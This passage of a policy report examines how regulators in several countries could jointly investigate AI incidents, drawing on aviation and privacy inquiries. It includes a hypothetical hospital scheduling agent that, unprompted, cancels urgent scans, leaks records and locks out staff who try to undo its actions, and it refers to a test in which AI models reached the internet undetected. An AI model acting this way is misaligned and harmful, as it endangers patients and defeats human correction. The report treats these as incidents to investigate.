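The task force receives reports, but nothing public suggests that it can compel testimony or must publish its findings. Intelligence and defence officials run it, so they may treat much of what it receives as a national security matter. That could help them respond to a dangerous flaw, but would make the information harder to share with a state attorney general or the AI Office. Foreign regulators should not plan an inquiry around reports that only the task force holds.

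### The international review of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a temporary panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened in April 2019. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. China and many other countries had grounded the model before the FAA did. The FAA had certified the MAX as safe, so it needed to persuade other authorities to trust its work again.

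The panel brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Hart, a former chair of the NTSB, led it. It reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft's automated flight controls, including the MCAS software involved in both crashes. It did not investigate the cause of either crash or decide when the aircraft could fly again.

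The FAA and Boeing briefed the experts and gave them certification documents. The panel had no power to compel evidence, but both organisations had a strong reason to cooperate while airlines could not fly the aircraft. In October 2019 the panel published 12 recommendations. Among its main findings were:

- Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function, and information about it was scattered, so FAA staff did not understand it well enough.
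- The FAA should assess how a change affects the whole aircraft and its crew, instead of considering each altered part separately.
- Some Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf showed signs of being under undue pressure.

Congress acted on several of the same problems in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and prohibited them from interfering with employees who work on the FAA's behalf. The panel was only one of several inquiries that led to the Act. In February 2024 another expert panel found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

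The members also kept their own powers. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the EU's aviation agency followed in January 2021 after its own review, and China waited until December 2021 to set out its conditions. Although they had a shared report on what had gone wrong, they were not equally confident in the repair.

A similar panel could review how OpenAI designed, approved and monitored the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its members would not need to agree on whether OpenAI had broken a law. Finding someone to convene it would be the hardest part, because no American agency had certified OpenAI's models and none needs to restore its reputation abroad. The AI Office is the best candidate because it can restrict models in the EU, which gives a developer some reason to cooperate.

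### A treaty, a standing agreement or a temporary panel

Governments could build on these examples in three ways:

| Design | How soon it could start | Access to evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty like aviation's | Probably after years of negotiation | States accept duties to investigate and admit one another | A state can still refuse to cooperate |
| Standing agreement among willing regulators | Perhaps one or two years | Each partner uses its own national powers | Countries with important developers may stay out |
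| Temporary panel | Weeks, if the developer and a convening authority agree | Whatever the developer and its regulators provide | It starts from nothing each time and may have no power to compel |

A treaty would give states the clearest rights, but it would come too late for the next few incidents. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted the first version of Annex 13 in 1951. ICAO still mostly sets the rules, while states carry out the investigations.

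A treaty body's own inquiries can also fail if a state withholds evidence. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where police arrested a journalist on board. ICAO investigators confirmed in their first report, in January 2022, that the threat was false, but they could not identify who was responsible. They established the involvement of senior Belarusian officials only after an air traffic controller left Belarus and gave them evidence.

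Securities regulators offer a good model for a standing agreement. Since 2002, more than 120 of them have joined a multilateral memorandum of understanding on sharing evidence. Before a regulator can sign, it must show that its national law lets it obtain information for foreign partners and share it. This addresses a weakness of ordinary memoranda, in which regulators can promise help that the law forbids. Regulators from several Canadian provinces have signed, so state authorities such as California's attorney general could join an AI agreement if their laws allow it.

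For AI, the most practical choice is a standing agreement that lets its members set up a temporary panel after an incident. Members would settle the legal gateways, the confidentiality terms and how to choose a chair in advance, then choose the experts once they knew what had happened. A panel on the hospital agent would need doctors and specialists in scheduling software, while one on the Hugging Face intrusion would need people who can test advanced models and reconstruct a hack. Government AI safety institutes, which began working together in an international network in November 2024, could supply some of them.

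### Does the aviation analogy hold?

Countries cooperate on air crash investigations partly because the arrangement is reciprocal. A French airliner may crash in the United States or an American one in France, so each country gains from letting the other take part. Most developers of the most capable AI models are in the United States or China, but their models could harm people anywhere. The two governments may therefore see only drawbacks in a duty to admit foreign investigators.

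The imbalance is real, but aviation had a similar one. American companies dominated airliner production after the Second World War, and the United States still hosted the conference that produced the Chicago Convention, because its airlines wanted to fly abroad. AI developers also want foreign customers, and the EU can make access to its market conditional on cooperation. This works only on companies that sell there, and it works poorly for a small country whose market a developer could leave without losing much revenue.

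Air crashes and AI incidents also differ in who controls the evidence. After a crash, the country where it happened usually controls the wreckage, so the manufacturer and its government have to deal with that country. After an AI incident, the developer may hold almost all the evidence on its own servers, although the victim may have useful evidence too, as Hugging Face did. Regulators require aircraft to carry flight recorders, and legislators could similarly require AI developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and store a copy with an independent custodian.

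Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so investigators get to know both companies and their aircraft from case to case. Investigators of the most advanced AI models would also deal with only a few developers, which makes the analogy stronger. It is weaker for products built on those models, because thousands of companies can make something like the hospital agent, and anyone with a copy of a published model can change it.

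AI investigators also lack aviation's decades of practice. Annex 13 works partly because officials already know what an accredited representative does and whom to call. AI investigators therefore have good reason to start with near misses and smaller incidents, where procedural mistakes would do less harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board needed a few years to settle its methods, and an AI board that waited for a disaster would have to work out its own during its hardest case.

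National security is the most serious difference. The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft and excludes military ones, so states can admit foreign investigators to an airliner crash without opening their air forces to inspection. AI has no such clear division, because the same model may help a hospital manage appointments and a defence ministry find flaws in an enemy's software. A government could plausibly cite national security to refuse access to the model, even after a purely civilian accident.

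Rivalry makes this worse, though it does not always prevent cooperation. China joined the 737 MAX panel during its trade war with the United States, but its airlines flew about a quarter of the MAX aircraft then in service, so it had a direct interest in the findings. By contrast, OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and American officials would worry that Chinese experts might learn how to build a better model or attack an existing one. An agreement that had to include both countries would probably give investigators very little access.

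Countries that already share sensitive information could begin without waiting for the others. They could also limit what a panel sees. To explain the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, investigators would need to know how the models reached the internet, who could have stopped them and why no alarm worked. They would not need to take the model weights or publish the software flaw. If a government still withheld evidence, the panel should state in its report what it had asked for and which questions it could not answer.

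## A timetable for an inquiry across several countries

Canadian privacy regulators spent 37 months investigating ChatGPT. By the time they published their findings, OpenAI had retired both of the models they examined. Other joint inquiries have finished within a year, so an inquiry into a serious AI incident need not take three years. But a one-year timetable works only if the authorities set the main dates at the start and decide what they will do if a partner or the company fails to do its part.

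### How long joint inquiries take

| Inquiry | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, four Canadian offices | 4 April 2023 | 6 May 2026 | 37 months |
| Clearview AI, the same four offices | February 2020 | 2 February 2021 | 12 months |
| 23andMe, Canada and the UK | 10 June 2024 | 17 June 2025 | 12 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX review | 29 April 2019 | 11 October 2019 | 5½ months |
| Annex 13 target, preliminary report | Day of the accident | 30 days later | 1 month |
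| Annex 13 target, final report | Day of the accident | 12 months later | 12 months |

The length of each inquiry depends partly on the starting date used. *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation* (Lifshitz, Hung and Crimi, 2026) gives the ChatGPT dates, which begin with the federal office's own case, a month before the other three joined. The 23andMe inquiry is counted from its public announcement to the day of the fine, which appears in the ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025). Counted from the company's first breach report in October 2023, it took 20 months.

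The 737 MAX panel was the quickest, but it took almost twice as long as planned. The FAA (2019) expected the work to take 90 days from a first meeting on 29 April. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), is dated 165 days after that meeting. The panel's participants cooperated, and it had no legal decisions to write.

The Annex 13 figures are targets, and states often miss the 12-month target for the final report. Ethiopia took 45 months to publish its final report on flight 302. If a state cannot finish within 12 months, the annex requires an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, so that the public knows how far the investigation has progressed.

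Regulators can be just as slow when they work alone. *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives figures for the year to March 2026. The office took 28 months on average to close the ten business cases that it found well-founded and conditionally resolved, the outcome it later reached on ChatGPT. The 28 cases that ended as "well-founded and resolved", like 23andMe, averaged 20 months. These are too few cases to prove that joint work saves time, but there is no sign in them that it causes long delays. The office's workload may matter more, because the complaints it received about businesses more than doubled that year, from 1,458 to 3,044.

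### What slowed each case

The four Canadian offices finished their own tests of ChatGPT in May 2024, just over a year after the investigation began, but took almost two more years to publish. In that time they wrote a preliminary report, discussed it with OpenAI in repeated meetings, assessed the company's new safeguards and negotiated commitments, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. It is unclear how long each step took. Scassa writes that large American companies regularly challenge Canadian regulators' jurisdiction, as OpenAI did here.

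Clearview did the same, but much later in its case. It raised the point only after the offices sent it their preliminary findings on 29 October 2020, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Its reply of 20 November also made other new arguments. The company suggested that the offices suspend the investigation and not publish a final report. They refused, answered the arguments in the report and published it less than 11 weeks after the reply. A late challenge therefore need not cause a long delay if the regulators keep to their timetable.

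The main problem in the 23andMe investigation was the company's slow and incomplete answers, which led to several rounds of follow-up questions. The company blamed staff absences, lawsuits and job cuts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The two regulators saved time at the start because they already had a memorandum allowing them to share evidence. They also carried on without a forensic report the company withheld. On 24 March 2025, the day after 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, the ICO issued its provisional findings and proposed fine (Digital Policy Alert's *OPC and ICO issued provisional findings and intent to fine 23andMe* (2025)). It heard the company in person on 30 April and announced the final fine seven weeks later.

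In both 12-month cases, the regulators needed eight or nine months to reach provisional findings and about three more to finish. An AI inquiry should limit its final stage to a similar length. If the company introduces new safeguards after the authorities stop taking evidence, they can assess those safeguards in a follow-up report.

### What findings about a retired model are worth

OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 fifteen months into the Canadian inquiry and GPT-4 two years into it, after which findings about those models could no longer protect their users.

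Findings about how the company worked are still useful. OpenAI had released ChatGPT without a formal policy on keeping personal information and without measuring the accuracy of its answers about people. It could have repeated both mistakes with every new model. The regulators' interpretations of the law also remain useful, and Dufresne expects the findings to influence the design of other AI products.

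Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date much faster. OpenAI told the offices that it had not built its current models on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so a false answer from GPT-4 in 2024 is weak evidence about ChatGPT today. The overview published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia describes the findings as "still relevant" to OpenAI's later models and other services, but the full report says only that they may be relevant if OpenAI developed those products in a similar way. The full report's wording is easier to defend because the offices did not test the later models.

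Retiring a model can also help the company's case. The federal office cited the retirement of the two models as one reason it considered the complaint conditionally resolved. That is reasonable if the replacement is better, but a developer that releases a new model every few months could always argue that the problem is in the past. An inquiry should therefore cover how the company trains, tests and releases its models, and investigators should repeat their most important tests on whatever version is in use when they finish the draft.

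### A hospital incident in three countries

Suppose the hospital agent now manages appointments for five hospitals in Ontario, four in France and three in California. Its developer is still a Californian company with no office in Europe. The agent runs on rented servers in Ireland and uses a general-purpose model made by another company.

On Monday 1 March 2027, a few hours after an update, the agent starts cancelling urgent scans and sending patients' records to the wrong clinics. When staff restore the appointments, it removes their access to the booking system. Nobody told it to do this. By evening all 12 hospitals are using paper, and a patient in Lyon has died while waiting for a scan.

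Five authorities open enforcement investigations:

- California's attorney general and the FTC examine the developer's promise that a person checks every cancellation.
- Canada's federal privacy commissioner and Ontario's commissioner examine the leaked records. Ontario's health privacy law covers the hospitals, while the federal law covers records that leave the province.
- France's data protection authority, the CNIL, examines the leak from the French hospitals.

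The three countries' health ministries also appoint a separate safety team of doctors, software specialists and people from government AI safety institutes. No statute protects what witnesses tell this team. The five authorities promise in writing not to ask for the statements, but a court could still order the team to hand them over.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Disconnect the agent; alert the developer, police, cybersecurity agencies and health ministries | Hospitals |
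| 2 March | Send a preservation demand to the developer, the model's maker, the server owner and the hospitals | California, with the other four as co-signatories |
| 4 March | Report the leaked records to the CNIL | French hospitals |
| 5 March | Warn every customer to stop the agent from cancelling appointments or changing staff access | Health ministries |
| 10 March | Sign the sharing agreement and the waiver | Five authorities and the developer |
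| 15 March | Confirm California as lead and Canada's federal office as deputy; send identical questions | Five authorities |
| 31 March | Publish a preliminary report with interim safety advice | Safety team |
| April to July | Interview witnesses and test the faulty version | Safety and enforcement teams, with separate interviews |
| 30 July | Stop accepting new evidence, except for corrections | Lead authority |
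| 30 August | Send out the draft account of the facts for 60 days of comment | Lead authority |
| 29 October | Send comments | Developer, hospitals and participating authorities |
| 15–26 November | Hold a second round of comments on any finding that has changed | Lead authority |
| 13 December | Publish the shared account and the safety report | All teams |
| 14 January 2028 | Compare proposed orders and fines | Five authorities |
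| By 29 February 2028 | Announce separate decisions | Each authority |

Whichever authority learns of the incident first should call the others the same day rather than wait for formal notices, because the legal deadlines differ too much. French hospitals have 72 hours to report a leak of personal data. American health privacy rules allow up to 60 days for a large breach, so the US health department might not hear from the Californian hospitals until 30 April.

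The warning on 5 March does not explain why the agent failed, because hospitals need only know which permissions to remove, and they can tell that from their own logs. The preliminary report adds what investigators have established since then, such as whether a human attacker was involved. The police would need to answer that question early.

The authorities can realistically sign a sharing agreement on the tenth day only if they have already agreed on a standard text. The FTC should send its foreign partners everything they need by the end of July, because its power to share evidence with them may lapse at the end of September.

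Checking the developer's repair is a separate job from explaining the failure. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes a second group, the Technical Advisory Board, which reviewed Boeing's proposed corrections. Its members had taken no part in the aircraft's original certification. Before lifting the grounding, the FAA acted on all their recommendations about returning the aircraft to service. In the hospital case, specialists who did not work on the update could check the repair before any hospital reconnects the agent.

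All the staff numbers below are assumptions, in full-time posts across all the authorities.

| Team | March 2027 | April–July | August–December | January–February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Logs and other evidence | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Model testing | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Enforcement interviews and legal work | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety team | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 36 | 24 | 15 |

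This adds up to 320 person-months of work, or about 27 people for a year. The 737 MAX panel had a similar number of members, 28 according to AirInsight, but worked for less than half as long. The legal staff are the hardest to reduce because each of the five authorities has to write its own decision, while the evidence and testing teams can serve all of them.

Twelve months is ambitious for this group. The Clearview and 23andMe inquiries took that long with only privacy regulators involved, and neither included a safety team or repeated tests of an AI agent. If the developer contests every step, the enforcement decisions are more likely to take 18 to 24 months. The safety advice should still go out in March.

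### The same plan with three failures

On 10 March the developer's lawyers refuse to sign the waiver, so California can no longer rely on consent to send the company's documents abroad. The FTC and Canada's federal office can still use their statutory powers to share evidence, but the other authorities may have to demand the documents directly from the developer. This is hardest for the CNIL because the company has no French office.

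Hospitals can hand over their logs without the developer's consent, subject to patient privacy law, so the warning and the preliminary report still go out on time. The authorities probably can't interview the company's engineers jointly. The separate requests might add three or four months, and the shared account could include only facts that the authorities are allowed to disclose to one another.

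**A government classifies the evidence.** On 20 April the US government classifies the details of how the agent removed staff access. The agent had used a previously unknown flaw in software that military hospitals also run. Canadian and French investigators lose access to that part of the developer's logs. They keep the logs from their own hospitals, unless their governments agree to restrict those too.

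The lead authority asks for an unclassified summary by 3 May and waits at most eight weeks for it. Meanwhile, testers build a copy of the booking system with a harmless substitute for the flaw. Their tests can show whether the agent tries to lock staff out when it has the chance, but not how it did so in March. The shared account appears on time and lists the questions investigators could not answer. The privacy regulators can still decide on the leaked records, because that part of the case does not depend on the flaw.

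**One regulator settles early.** On 15 June, California accepts a payment and a promise that the developer will retire the faulty version. The inquiry loses its lead regulator, and the developer has less reason to cooperate with the others. If the developer also deletes the faulty version, nobody can finish the tests.

The sharing agreement can limit the damage if it requires 30 days' notice of any settlement. The other authorities would then have time to ask California to add terms requiring the developer to preserve the faulty version and to keep answering questions until the last authority closes its case. Canada's federal office takes over as lead, and the FTC becomes the main source of legal pressure inside the United States. The Californian settlement does not prevent France from fining the developer.

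The remaining authorities should also tell the developer in writing what they can still do. After the Clearview report, the company received a letter warning that three provincial bodies would seek binding orders if it ignored the recommendations, and that the federal office could go to court. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia quotes the letter. But nobody can recover the chance to compare remedies before the first announcement.

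These dates are estimates:

| Version of the plan | First safety warning | Shared account | Last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 5 March 2027 | 13 December 2027 | 29 February 2028 |
| Waiver refused | 5 March 2027 | April 2028 | June 2028 |
| Evidence classified | 5 March 2027 | 13 December 2027, with gaps | 29 February 2028 |
| California settles | 5 March 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 |

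A refused waiver causes the longest delay, and classification leaves the largest gap in the explanation. If two failures happened together, the authorities should publish the safety report without waiting for the decisions.

### A checklist for outsiders

Journalists, legislators and patients' families will seldom see the evidence itself. They can still judge an inquiry by asking these questions:

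1. **Who is taking part?** The authorities should name every participant, the lead and the law that each one is applying.
2. **How soon did they secure the evidence?** A preservation demand should go out within days, and should also reach the victims and the owners of the servers.
3. **When did people who could be harmed receive a warning?** A month is a reasonable limit for interim advice, even if the cause is still unknown.
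4. **Do the published dates separate the event, its discovery and the first notice?** A single "incident date" can hide months of delay.
5. **Did investigators test the system themselves?** If they relied on the company's results, they should identify which findings depend on them.
6. **Which version did they examine?** The report should state whether it is still in use and whether anyone repeated the tests on its successor.
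7. **What did the company or a government withhold?** The 23andMe report lists the missing documents and the company's reason for withholding them, which is good practice.
8. **Can witnesses speak freely?** Look for a safety team with its own staff and files, and a written rule on who may use its interviews.
9. **Can readers see the disagreements?** The company's response and any dissenting authority's comments should appear with the findings.
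10. **Do the orders fit together?** Each decision should mention the other fines and orders and explain how the authority took them into account.
11. **Who checks that the company keeps its promises?** Look for a named monitor, fixed deadlines and a public statement after each one.
12. **If the inquiry is late, have the authorities explained why?** After a year without a final report, they should publish what they have done, what remains and when they expect to finish.
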